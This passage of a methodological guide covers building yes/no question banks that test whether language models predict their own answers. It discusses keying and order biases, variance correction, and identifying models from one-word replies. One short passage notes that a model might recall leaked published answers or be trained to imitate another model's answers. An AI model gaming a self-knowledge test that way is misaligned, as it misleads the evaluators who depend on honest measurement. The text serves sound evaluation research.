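Both sets of predictions are off by 11 points on each question. The habit-only predictions contain no information about Finn, yet their squared error is half that of guessing 50% on both questions. A tester can tell the two sets apart by calculating s and b for the predictions as well as for the answers.

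Comparing a model's predictions with a constant prediction controls for a tendency to say no only if that tendency is the same for every item. In Huang and colleagues' study, it was stronger for acceptable acts than for violations. A model that had learned only when it tends to say no could therefore beat the constant prediction without any information about its judgment on any item.

The average keying bias in the study was −0.11, the same as in the example. It ranged from −0.05 for GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol to −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B. Much of the variation came from particular combinations of model and language, so a model's bias in German may differ from its bias in English.

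Lettered answers, such as "A: it was wrong" and "B: it was right", avoid the words yes and no but introduce other biases. Models chose the statement containing the term named in the question about 58% of the time, and the statement listed second about 55% of the time. Swapping the order cancels only the preference for the second statement.

### Undecided questions move most

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined these habits more closely with 20 moral dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million trials. The models first rated the two possible actions in each dilemma on numerical scales. The difference between the ratings gives a position θ, which is 0 when the model rates both actions equally. Huang then fitted the yes/no answers with the formula

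P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/w))

where P is the probability of endorsing an action, m is how far the wording shifts the model, and w is how gradually its answers change as θ changes. The sign before m depends on whether endorsing the action takes a yes or a no.

If m is half of w, the model endorses the action in a dilemma where θ is 0 62% of the time in one wording and 38% in the other. Where θ is four times w, the rates are 99% and 97%. Wording barely affects settled items, but it can reverse the usual answer to the low-stakes and contested items that a self-prediction test needs most.

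The largest effect was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off. It endorsed actions 91 percentage points less often when endorsing them meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no" (b = −0.46). The prompt listed "yes" before "no"; with the order reversed, the gap was 49 points. Some of the model's replies were unreadable, so these figures are less certain than most in the study. Turning reasoning on shrank the 91-point gap by 70 points, so a tester who changes the reasoning setting has to measure the bias again.

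A keying bias near zero can also come from two habits that cancel out. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of only 8 points in yes/no form, but when neutral letters replaced the words, it strongly favoured affirming whatever the question asked (+0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1). Averaging the two keyings still gives a usable judgment in this case, but switching from words to letters could change the model's answers considerably.

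### Is it always a lean towards no?

On questions with correct answers, models can lean towards yes or no depending on how the question is presented. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), tested 16 open models from four families on factual questions, half of which had yes as the correct answer and half no. They measured bias as the number of yes answers the models gave minus the number of no answers, divided by the number of questions. When the models saw only a question, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, all four families leaned towards yes. When the question was about a sentence shown just before it, three of the four leaned towards no. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reduced the bias in three families but not in the fourth.

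Bhatt and Ivanova removed nearly all the bias by measuring the average gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" on some of the questions and correcting for it on the rest. Accuracy also rose slightly. The correction relies on a set of questions whose correct answers are balanced between "yes" and "no". Contested questions have no correct answers to balance, but asking each one in two opposite wordings, so that "yes" to one means "no" to the other, achieves the same balance.

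In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) concluded that models lean towards answering "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. Five models answered questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. Asking "Is this clause valid?" instead of offering the choice "valid or void" raised the number of negative judgments by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

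The English counts, however, don't support the conclusion about disagreement. A model that rates a clause as valid should answer no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" GPT-4o chose the equivalent of "valid" 2,129 times when given both options, but answered no to the disagreement question only 1,476 times. Braun compared the noes with the number of "void" choices, which made the noes look too frequent. Applying Huang and colleagues' formula to the "agree" and "disagree" questions gives a bias of −0.01 for GPT-4o and between +0.10 and +0.15 for the other four models, which is a lean towards yes.

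Lack of knowledge may explain some of the variation. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) gave four models the same questions in yes/no and two-option form. The extra noes in the yes/no form were most common when a model didn't know the answer. Adding an "I don't know" option generally reduced them. Step-by-step reasoning tended to increase them, the opposite of what Huang found for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester therefore has to measure the bias on the question bank being used, rather than subtract a correction from another study.

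### Questions with "not"

A "not" in the question can change what "yes" means. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", "No, I don't agree" and "Yes, that's right, I don't agree" express the same judgment.

Huang and colleagues had models answer in a sentence that began with yes or no, then compared the opening word with a judging model's reading of the whole sentence. The two disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The judgments themselves had hardly changed. For the negative questions, story scores based on whole sentences had a correlation of 0.94 with scores from freely worded replies, but only 0.67 with scores based on the opening words of those same sentences.

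Three stronger judging setups checked the disagreements between the opening word and the sentence. Their verdicts matched the sentence in 93% to 96% of the negative cases but in only about half of the plain ones, so the opening word is even more reliable on plain questions than the 3.3% figure indicates.

The meaning of "yes" and "no" also depends on how an English negative question is phrased. After "Don't you think it was wrong?", 99% of usable replies used "yes" to mean "it was wrong" and "no" to mean that it wasn't. After questions like "Do you not agree?", only 22% used "yes" for "I agree" and "no" for "I don't".

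A question bank should leave out negative questions, and the prediction question should avoid "not" too. Otherwise a model might predict "yes", meaning it disagrees, and then answer "No, I don't agree". A scorer that checks only the first word would mark this as an error, even though the model predicted its judgment correctly.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

A single word at the end of a question can also change the answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 everyday decisions, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, or renting or buying a home. Each prompt asked for only yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options of every decision. The average share of yeses was:

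| Question | Plain | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The tagged versions are statements, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" The effect of "right?" on the first question ranged from +32 percentage points for an old open model, MythoMax, to −42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models were generally more likely to resist it. For the 45 models in the first version of the study, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reported a range from +32 to −32. Adding "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45, by 19.6 points on average.

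The effect of "maybe?" may come partly from its meaning, because a model can accept both that Luna might be better and that Willow might be. This explanation applies less to "Should I go with Luna?", where "maybe?" added only 4 points to the plain question.

The newer models resist "right?", but a stated preference can still sway them. When the prompt said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Items should therefore contain neither a tag nor a hint of the user's preference. The prediction question should also avoid both, because "You'd say yes, right?" could change the prediction without changing the answer it is supposed to match.

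Yes rates vary more among the plain questions than among the tags. When the first prompt includes both names, "Is Luna the better choice?" and "Should I go with Luna?" have yes rates 40 points apart, though someone writing a bank could easily treat them as the same item. The first question's 31% yes rate doesn't purely reflect a habit of saying no, because a model that considers both names equally good can consistently say that neither is the better choice. The keying formulas work best with terms that leave no middle ground, such as "allowed" and "forbidden". For comparisons like tea against coffee, b will include some real indifference.

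### When one answer affects the next

People's answers depend on what they have just been asked. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, but 57% did after a question about Al Gore.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured a similar effect in 22 open models. The test used 120 subjects, such as chess, with six yes/no questions about each. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked another about the same subject, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" This was done for 3,600 ordered pairs of questions, and the two versions of each conversation differed only in the inserted word.

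Changing the first answer changed the probability of a yes to the second question by 6 to 17 percentage points on average in 20 of the models. The small Qwen3 0.6B was the most sensitive, with a change of 71 points. The direction also varied with the model and the prompt. An earlier yes made a later yes more likely in every pair of questions for Qwen3 0.6B, but in only 19% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. For one version of Qwen3 4B, the share was 12% when the prompt asked the model to act as a survey respondent and 81% when the prompt asked it to act as a helpful assistant.

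Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the networks and found that the first answer shifts the model's activations in a direction that is similar across topics. Removing this one direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. Later parts of the network respond to the shift differently from model to model, so an earlier yes can push the next answer toward yes in one model and toward no in another.

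By contrast, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found almost no interaction between questions sent together to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked it to choose between two labels for a text, sending that question either alone or with 1 to 128 unrelated yes/no questions. The average probability changed by less than 0.001. Adding a related question made no real difference either.

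The two results are compatible because the models receive the questions differently. In a chat, the model reads the earlier answer before the next question. Jev returns all its answers at once, so it has no earlier answer to read.

With a chat model, it is therefore worth starting a fresh conversation for each item. If fifty items shared one conversation, an accidental yes to the first could affect the rest. Shuffling the items would spread this influence but not remove it. The influence could also distort the self-prediction score, because the model would make its prediction in a conversation with different earlier answers, or none. With a service like Jev, it is reasonable to bundle items after checking that some of them get the same probabilities alone and together.

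### Refusals, "it depends" and the first word

Huang and colleagues estimated how much indecision a forced yes or no hides. When models could answer in a free sentence, 85% of replies took a clear side. When the reply had to start with yes or no, 99% had a readable opening word. But about 7% of the replies to plain questions opened with a clear yes or no and then, according to the judging model, took both sides or no position. Native speakers who checked a sample were more lenient, usually counting a reply with a reservation as taking a side.

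A "no" is especially ambiguous. Parikh had a person read 47 longer replies that began with "no", and 24 of them were refusals or versions of "it depends". When the whole reply is "no", the tester can't tell whether it is one of these. Asking the question in both directions also helps here. A model that says no to both "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and "Is it acceptable to eat meat?" has not stated a judgment, and the tester can ask for a full sentence to find out whether it is refusing, undecided or just inclined to say no.

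Offering "neither" as a third answer can affect the choice between yes and no. When Rajput and colleagues gave Jev a third label that was clearly irrelevant, the odds between the original two still changed, typically by enough to turn a 50% chance into 55%. The tester should therefore decide whether to offer "neither" before any answers are measured.

Scoring only the first word used to be much riskier. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the option with the highest first-word probability matched the one the model chose in its written reply. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed in up to 66% of cases, partly because the model refused to answer or started with a phrase such as "Sure". Newer models follow the format better. In Braun's study, 99.4% of replies to the yes/no questions were just "yes" or "no".

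Even when the first word is the answer, its probability may be a poor measure of how evenly the model's answers split between yes and no. Kang read the probabilities of forced answers from Qwen3 4B and found them close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. The result comes from only one small model, but it is a reason to check the probabilities against sampled answers before using them as yes rates.

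The most thorough alternative is to let the model answer in its own words and have another model classify the reply. In Huang's study of dilemmas, two judging models from different developers both found a clear decision in 97.5% of such replies, and they never disagreed about which side a reply took. Classifying replies this way roughly doubles the number of model calls, so a tester might reserve it for long replies and for items where the model gives the same answer in both keyings.

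### How many versions of each item?

Four versions of each item are enough to separate the judgment from the main habits:

| | "Answer yes or no" | "Answer no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Is it acceptable to eat meat? | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Comparing the rows measures the keying bias, and comparing the columns shows whether the order of the answer words matters. The columns are also used to check order stability. Each prediction question should use the same keying and order as the answer it predicts.

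A tester who can run only two versions should use both keyings with the answer words in the same order, such as versions 1 and 3. If the model favours the first word listed, this shifts its answers towards "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other, so averaging the two cancels the effect. With versions 1 and 4, both shifts would be towards "wrong".

Testing 100 items in four versions, with five samples of each version, takes 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 calls. The self-predictions take another 2,000, and so do the predictions about AI assistants in general, for a total of 6,000 calls per model. Six models take 36,000 calls, and each model's measured answers can also serve as a comparison for the other five. Parikh's three questions, each asked plain and with the two tags, take 1,440 short calls per model and cost about a dollar. At that rate, 6,000 calls would cost around four dollars,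 though models that reason before answering can cost much more.

With twenty answers per item, the standard error of one item's keying bias can reach 11 percentage points, which is too large to judge a single item. Averaging over 100 items reduces the sampling error to about one point, small enough to detect a bias the size of Huang and colleagues' average.

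## How is a question bank checked for telling models apart?

Even carefully worded items are useless for testing self-knowledge if every model answers them the same way. The tester therefore has to check that answers to an item vary more between models than they do when the same model answers it again.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose six models each answer an item eight times. Even if all six have a true yes rate of 0.5, their measured rates will vary. The variance of a rate p measured with K samples is p(1 − p)/K, which here is 0.25/8, or about 0.03. The standard deviation is about 0.18, so one model may easily answer yes three times and another six times without any real difference between them.

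The law of total variance, on which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* relies, also applies to differences between models on one item:

variance of measured rates = variance of true yes rates + average of p(1 − p)/K

The tester doesn't know the true rates, but r(1 − r)/(K − 1), where r is a model's measured rate, gives the right noise on average. Here is the correction for four items, with invented answers from six models:

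| Item | Yes answers out of 8, by model | Measured variance | Noise | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hot dog a sandwich? | 8, 8, 7, 1, 0, 0 | 0.256 | 0.005 | 0.251 |
| Is cereal a soup? | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Is autumn better than spring? | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 0.031 | 0.032 | −0.001 |
| Do whales breathe air? | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six identical models would typically show the same spread as the models do on the autumn item, so that spread is weak evidence that the item tells them apart. The cereal item separates only one model from the rest, which is useful if that is the model under test.

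With six models, the estimate of variance between models is rough. Among items on which all six have a yes rate of 0.5, about one in twenty will show a measured variance above 0.07 by chance. A tester who screens 200 such items will find about ten that seem to tell the models apart, and will find that most of them don't when the models are sampled again.

The correction removes only sampling noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variance due to items, prompt wordings and repetitions. Repeating one wording more often doesn't reduce the variance between wordings. Suppose two models share a judgment of 0.61 that an act was wrong, but have keying biases of −0.05 and −0.19, the extremes among the models in Huang and colleagues' study. The first will answer yes to "Was it wrong?" 56% of the time and the second 42%,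 so their usual answers differ even though they share the same judgment. A tester who wants items that divide models by judgment should therefore calculate the spread from the average of both keyings.

### Discrimination in test theory

School exam designers have long measured how well an item separates test takers, a property they call discrimination. The classical measure, as *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) describes it, is the correlation between getting the item right and the total score. True/false questions can score poorly on this measure. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history test for language models, they had an average discrimination of 0.25, the lowest of any format, while one multiple-choice format reached 0.61. Guessing may be part of the reason, since a guess on a true/false question is right half the time.

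Item response theory puts the same idea into a formula. A test taker of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a is the discrimination. If a is 1, someone one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and someone one unit below 27%. If a is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that high discrimination helps most when the difficulty is close to the test taker's ability. An item that everyone gets right provides little information whatever its a.

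This theory doesn't transfer well to questions of taste, which have no correct answers and so no total score. An item about window seats might divide models evenly and be unrelated to their other answers. Its correlation with any total would be near zero, yet it could be one of the best items in the bank. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses an extension of the theory that is a closer fit. It places models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item affects the answer, so two models with the same overall score can succeed on different questions. Differences of this kind matter for a self-prediction bank, because two models may each say yes to half the items but not the same half.

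A question's discrimination also seems to depend heavily on its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated discrimination for the same questions in several languages and found an average rank correlation of only about 0.10 between languages. Noisy estimates may explain some of the low correlation, but a tester who translates or rewrites a question should check again that it tells models apart.

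### How many items does it take?

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Six items allow 64 patterns of answers and seven allow 128, so telling 94 models apart takes at least seven items.

Real items carry less than one bit. If H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the information in one answer about which model gave it is H of the models' average yes rate minus the average of H over their individual yes rates. Dividing log₂ 94, or 6.55 bits, by that information gives the minimum number of items:

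| How the models answer each item | Bits per answer | Minimum for 94 models |
|---|---|---|
| Half always say yes, half always say no | 1 | 7 |
| Half say yes 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.53 | 13 |
| A tenth always say yes, the rest always say no | 0.47 | 14 |
| Half say yes 70% of the time, half 30% | 0.12 | 56 |

Correlated items raise these numbers further. If the models that call a hot dog a sandwich are also the ones that call a burger a sandwich, the second item adds almost no information.

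Testing self-prediction takes far more items than telling models apart. Even if seven yes/no items gave each of 94 models a different pattern of answers, at least two models would differ on only one item, because at most 64 such patterns can all differ from one another in two or more places. One item is not enough to compare how well each of those two models predicts itself.

### Screening in the Quine Test

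Babu and colleagues screened the items for *The Quine Test* before they used them. They started with 200 choices between two options, in eight categories that included ethics, AI governance and taste. Six models answered every item in both option orders, six times in all, which took 7,200 calls. Before they looked at the results, the researchers fixed the rules for keeping an item:

- At least 90% of the replies had to be readable.
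- At least five of the six models had to prefer the same option in both orders.
- The remaining items would then be ranked by how much the models disagreed, with a limit on each category.

This left 110 items. All 90 rejected items failed the second rule, and the ranking by disagreement removed none. The screening therefore selected items for stable answers, not for how well they divided models.

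The finished bank distinguishes between models on average. By the similarity scores given earlier, two different models were about five times as far from a perfect match as two runs of the same model. Some of the 110 items may still contribute nothing to this difference.

The second rule was also stricter than the researchers had intended. They had planned to require four stable models out of six, and 40 of the 90 rejected items would have met that standard. An item can also fail by chance when order has no effect on the models' answers. If a model picks one option 70% of the time in either order, and answers three times per order, its two majority choices will agree only 66% of the time. An item would pass about a third of the time if all six models had this 70% preference, and 96% of the time if they all had a 90% preference.

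Babu and colleagues included taste items as a control, expecting the answers to reveal nothing about which model gave them. Most of these items failed, and only two made it into the final 110.

They also screened the models, because some have no stable preferences to measure. They tested each model with the options in both orders, since a model that always picks the first option would look perfectly decisive in only one. A model had to keep its choice on at least 70% of the trial items when the options were swapped. Llama 3.1 8B (22.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%) fell short, while Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 70B did best, with 90%.

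### Identifying a model from one-word answers

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used low-stakes questions, with much more success, to identify which model is really behind a name on a commercial service. The questions came from Parikh's One-Word Census and included "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". The test covered 94 models that had each answered at least 90 of the 96 questions eight or more times at temperature 1.

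A model's profile is the count of each answer it gave. To identify an unknown model, the method calculates how likely each profile makes the new answers. The score for one candidate is

Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 V)]

with the sum taken over the new answers. Here n is how often the candidate gave that answer to that question, N is the number of answers in its profile for the question, and V is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The highest score wins. Adding 0.1 keeps a single new answer from ruling a candidate out completely.

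Most of the evidence comes from unusual answers that a model repeats. Suppose each profile holds six answers, V is 10, and the unknown model answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. A candidate that gave this answer all six times scores ln(6.1/7), or −0.14, and one that never gave it scores ln(0.1/7), or −4.25. By this estimate, the first is 61 times as likely to have given the answer. If the unknown model instead gives the more common answer "lavender", and one candidate gave it six times and another five, the ratio is only 1.2.

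Parikh held out two of each model's eight answers, built the profiles from the other six, and repeated this until every answer had been held out once. The share of models correctly identified was:

| Questions | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. Forty questions asked once do slightly better than twenty asked twice, so new questions help slightly more than repeats.

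The scoring method strongly affects how well models can be told apart. On the 66 questions that every model answered all eight times, scoring forty answers by likelihood identified 92% of models. A simpler method, which counts matches with each model's most common answer, identified 76%, because it ignores the less common answers that also distinguish models. Recording only whether a model usually answers yes or no, instead of its yes rate, loses information in the same way.

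#### Choosing the questions

Parikh also tested whether some questions identify models better than others. A program chose questions one at a time, always adding the one that most raised the probability assigned to the correct model. It used half of each model's answers to choose and the other half to score, then swapped the halves. With two answers per question, ten chosen questions identified 81.1% of models and ten random ones identified 67.5%. With 25 questions, the gap was smaller, at 97.1% against 92.7%.

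Without that separation, the program would partly have selected lucky answers. Luck had a visible effect even so, as the two halves' first ten questions had only four in common: bird, dessert, landmark and reptile. Many questions carry similar information, so a question's rank means little.

#### System prompts, other hosts and later weeks

A system prompt makes identification harder. When fourteen models answered 31 questions again under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the number of answers. A prompt with a made-up persona called Ava lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. With four answers to each of the 31 questions, the method still identified 94% of models under the assistant prompt and 91% under the Ava prompt.

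The fourteen models' most common answers matched those from runs weeks to three months earlier on 89% of questions. Two halves of a single day's answers matched on 84%, though each half had fewer samples. This measure therefore shows no sign of drift. In a blind test on a different host, the method identified all ten models using the full set of questions and eight of the ten using the best twenty questions.

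*One Token Is Enough* (2026) applied the criterion at the start of this section more directly. It compared two halves of one model's answers with the answers of different models, using 165 models and ten short tasks in four languages. The cutoff was set so that the method failed to match a model to itself as often as it wrongly matched two different models, and each error occurred 7.3% of the time. With only about 120 one-token queries, the error rate was 10.6%. Collecting all the data took about 326,000 requests and cost less than 35 dollars.

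### Why did taste items fail in one study and work in the other?

Naming a smell is no more important than choosing between two pictures, so low stakes can't be why the taste items in the Quine Test failed. The two studies differ in at least three other ways.

A question that asks a model to name something has dozens of possible answers. Models mostly give the popular ones, so the few that answer "petrichor" are easy to distinguish. A question with two options can only split the models into two groups, and a consistent minority answer is much less distinctive when 30 other models share it.

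The naming questions, such as "Name a smell", also avoid position bias because they list no options. When a question lists two options, a small bias toward the first or second position can decide the answer if the model would otherwise be about equally likely to choose either.

Babu and colleagues rejected an item if two of the six models were unstable on it, while Parikh's method uses every answer and weights it by how informative it is. A 70–30 lean counts as weak evidence, but forty of them can add up. Many of the rejected taste items may have had real leans of this size.

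Neither study tested these explanations separately. A tester could do so by scoring the rejected taste items by likelihood, or by turning naming questions into yes/no items such as "Is petrichor a better smell than lavender?" The second test would show how much the models still differ when they no longer choose the words. Until someone runs it, the 92.5% can't be used to predict how well forty yes/no items would tell models apart. Low-stakes yes/no items are still worth piloting, with both keyings and both answer orders, and the tester should keep those with a clear corrected spread even if some models are undecided on them.

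### Moral judgments and follow-up questions

Two other studies come closer to yes/no items. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model can be recognized in one language from its moral judgments in another. They had eight models judge stories in six languages, which produced 48 profiles. Each profile lists how strongly one model condemned each story in one language. They subtracted the average judgment of all the models on each story, then the model's own average, and looked for the profile most similar to it among the other 47.

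For 39 of the 48 profiles, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance. When Huang and colleagues didn't subtract the average judgments, the number fell to 25, because so much of every profile is common to all the models. These results are for choices between lettered statements; when the models answered in free sentences, only 15 of the 48 profiles matched. The researchers suggest that free sentences hide degrees of opinion, since 81% of the story scores were entirely one way or the other, compared with 49% for lettered answers. They didn't report the number of matches for replies of just "yes" or "no".

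They also compared the correlation between profiles for different kinds of story:

| Stories | Same model, different languages | Different models, same language |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable acts | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Contested acts | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Clear violations | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The gap disappears on clear violations, which every model labels as wrong. Subtracting the average judgments still leaves a weak model-specific pattern on these items, but using it would take many of them.

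The models disagreed most about the acceptable acts. Two models' scores differed by 0.25 on average on those stories, by 0.14 on the contested ones and by 0.06 on the violations. The researchers had sorted the stories beforehand, largely by how wrong people had rated the acts, so agreement among people was a poor guide to agreement among models. Dropping every item that people find easy may therefore remove some of the items that best tell models apart.

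In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) let a model answer a question, then asked it roughly 50 yes/no follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" They recorded the probability of a yes to each. A simple linear classifier could often use these probabilities to tell models of different sizes apart almost perfectly, even within one family. Using only the models' stated confidence worked much less well.

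The classifier does not check whether the replies are true. If 80% of a model's replies state that its responses are free from bias, that rate can identify the model whether or not it is biased. The task was also easier than Parikh's because it involved a handful of models instead of 94, and the classifier was trained on many examples from each.

Two of their other findings are useful for a yes/no bank. In the related task of predicting whether a model's answer was correct, yes rates from sampled replies worked nearly as well as the true probabilities. Adding more questions also helped, but by less each time.

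### Keeping the bank useful

A bank that works for one group of models may not work for another. If a tester keeps the items that divide six models, a seventh may give the popular answer to every item. Parikh expects the advantage of chosen questions to be smaller on models outside the original 94. Scoring on fresh samples doesn't reveal this problem, because the samples come from the same models. The tester can detect it by choosing items using some of the models and checking the spread of answers on the others, keeping closely related models on the same side of the split.

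Any question bank is limited in how well it can separate closely related models. With all 96 questions, every remaining error in Parikh's study confused two members of one family. Models from different companies can also answer alike. Writer's Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match, though this doesn't prove that one derives from the other. Changing a model's settings can also make it resemble another model, as when Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off gave the same answers as the older Kimi K2. Such similar models are the hardest outsiders to compare against in a test of self-knowledge, so the tester should report how many questions separate the model from its closest match.

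Published items can leak into training data. If the tester has also published each model's yes rates, a later model might recall them to predict its own answers or those of its relatives. In Parikh's setting, a company could deliberately train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's answers, or hide an answer key in the system prompt. Parikh suggests holding back a changing set of secret questions but hasn't tested this. The approach seems feasible because random sets of 40 questions identified between 89% and 94% of models. Each new yes/no item would need a pilot, a popular expected answer and a spread measurement before it could replace an old one.

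A model can also change while its name stays the same. When Babu and colleagues loaded a Mistral model using a name without a version number, the software loaded an older version than they intended. They noticed because its choices matched the intended model's on only 85% of items, whereas a single version run on two hosts matched itself on 92.5%.

Parikh found a worse case on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Of 96 combinations of model and host, 92 answered like the model they were listed as. One listed as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Gemma 4, called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and charged for exactly the number of tokens Gemma 4 would use. The host said it was serving the official Llama release but did not address the token counts. On the day of the check, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick that didn't specify a host came back with that host's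 token counts.

A mix-up like this would ruin a self-prediction test, because the measured answers could come from one model and the predictions from another. To avoid it, the tester can use the same host and model version throughout, collect answers and predictions on the same day, and record the date and settings. Repeating a short set of items with known answers at the start and end of each session would catch most substitutions.

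Hidden text added by the provider is harder to control. OpenRouter billed Grok 4.7 for 1,247 input tokens on a one-line question, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, so Grok was reading a long instruction the user hadn't written. The bank therefore measures the model together with this text, which is not a problem as long as the text is the same in both conversations.

### Why identification is not self-knowledge

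In all of these studies, the researcher identifies the model by comparing its answers with a record, and no model predicts anything. A model's answers could identify it even if it couldn't predict them.

A test of self-knowledge still needs the differences, because the same predictions are right for any two models whose usual answers are the same.

But a bank can identify models reliably and still be useless for this purpose. Suppose model A has a yes rate of 0.95 on each of 100 items and model B has a yes rate of 0.75. With one answer per item, A will give about 95 yeses and B about 75, and A will almost always give more. Yet both models usually answer yes to each item, so "yes" is the right prediction for both on all 100. Only a test of predicted yes rates could use the difference.

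The tester should therefore also count the items on which each pair of models usually gives different answers, and confirm these differences on a second batch of samples. Five such items are too few. Even if A predicted its own answers correctly on all five and B predicted A's answers wrongly on all five, a result that one-sided would occur by chance 6% of the time, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way. With six items, this falls to 3%. The test would need considerably more items if A predicted itself well but not perfectly.
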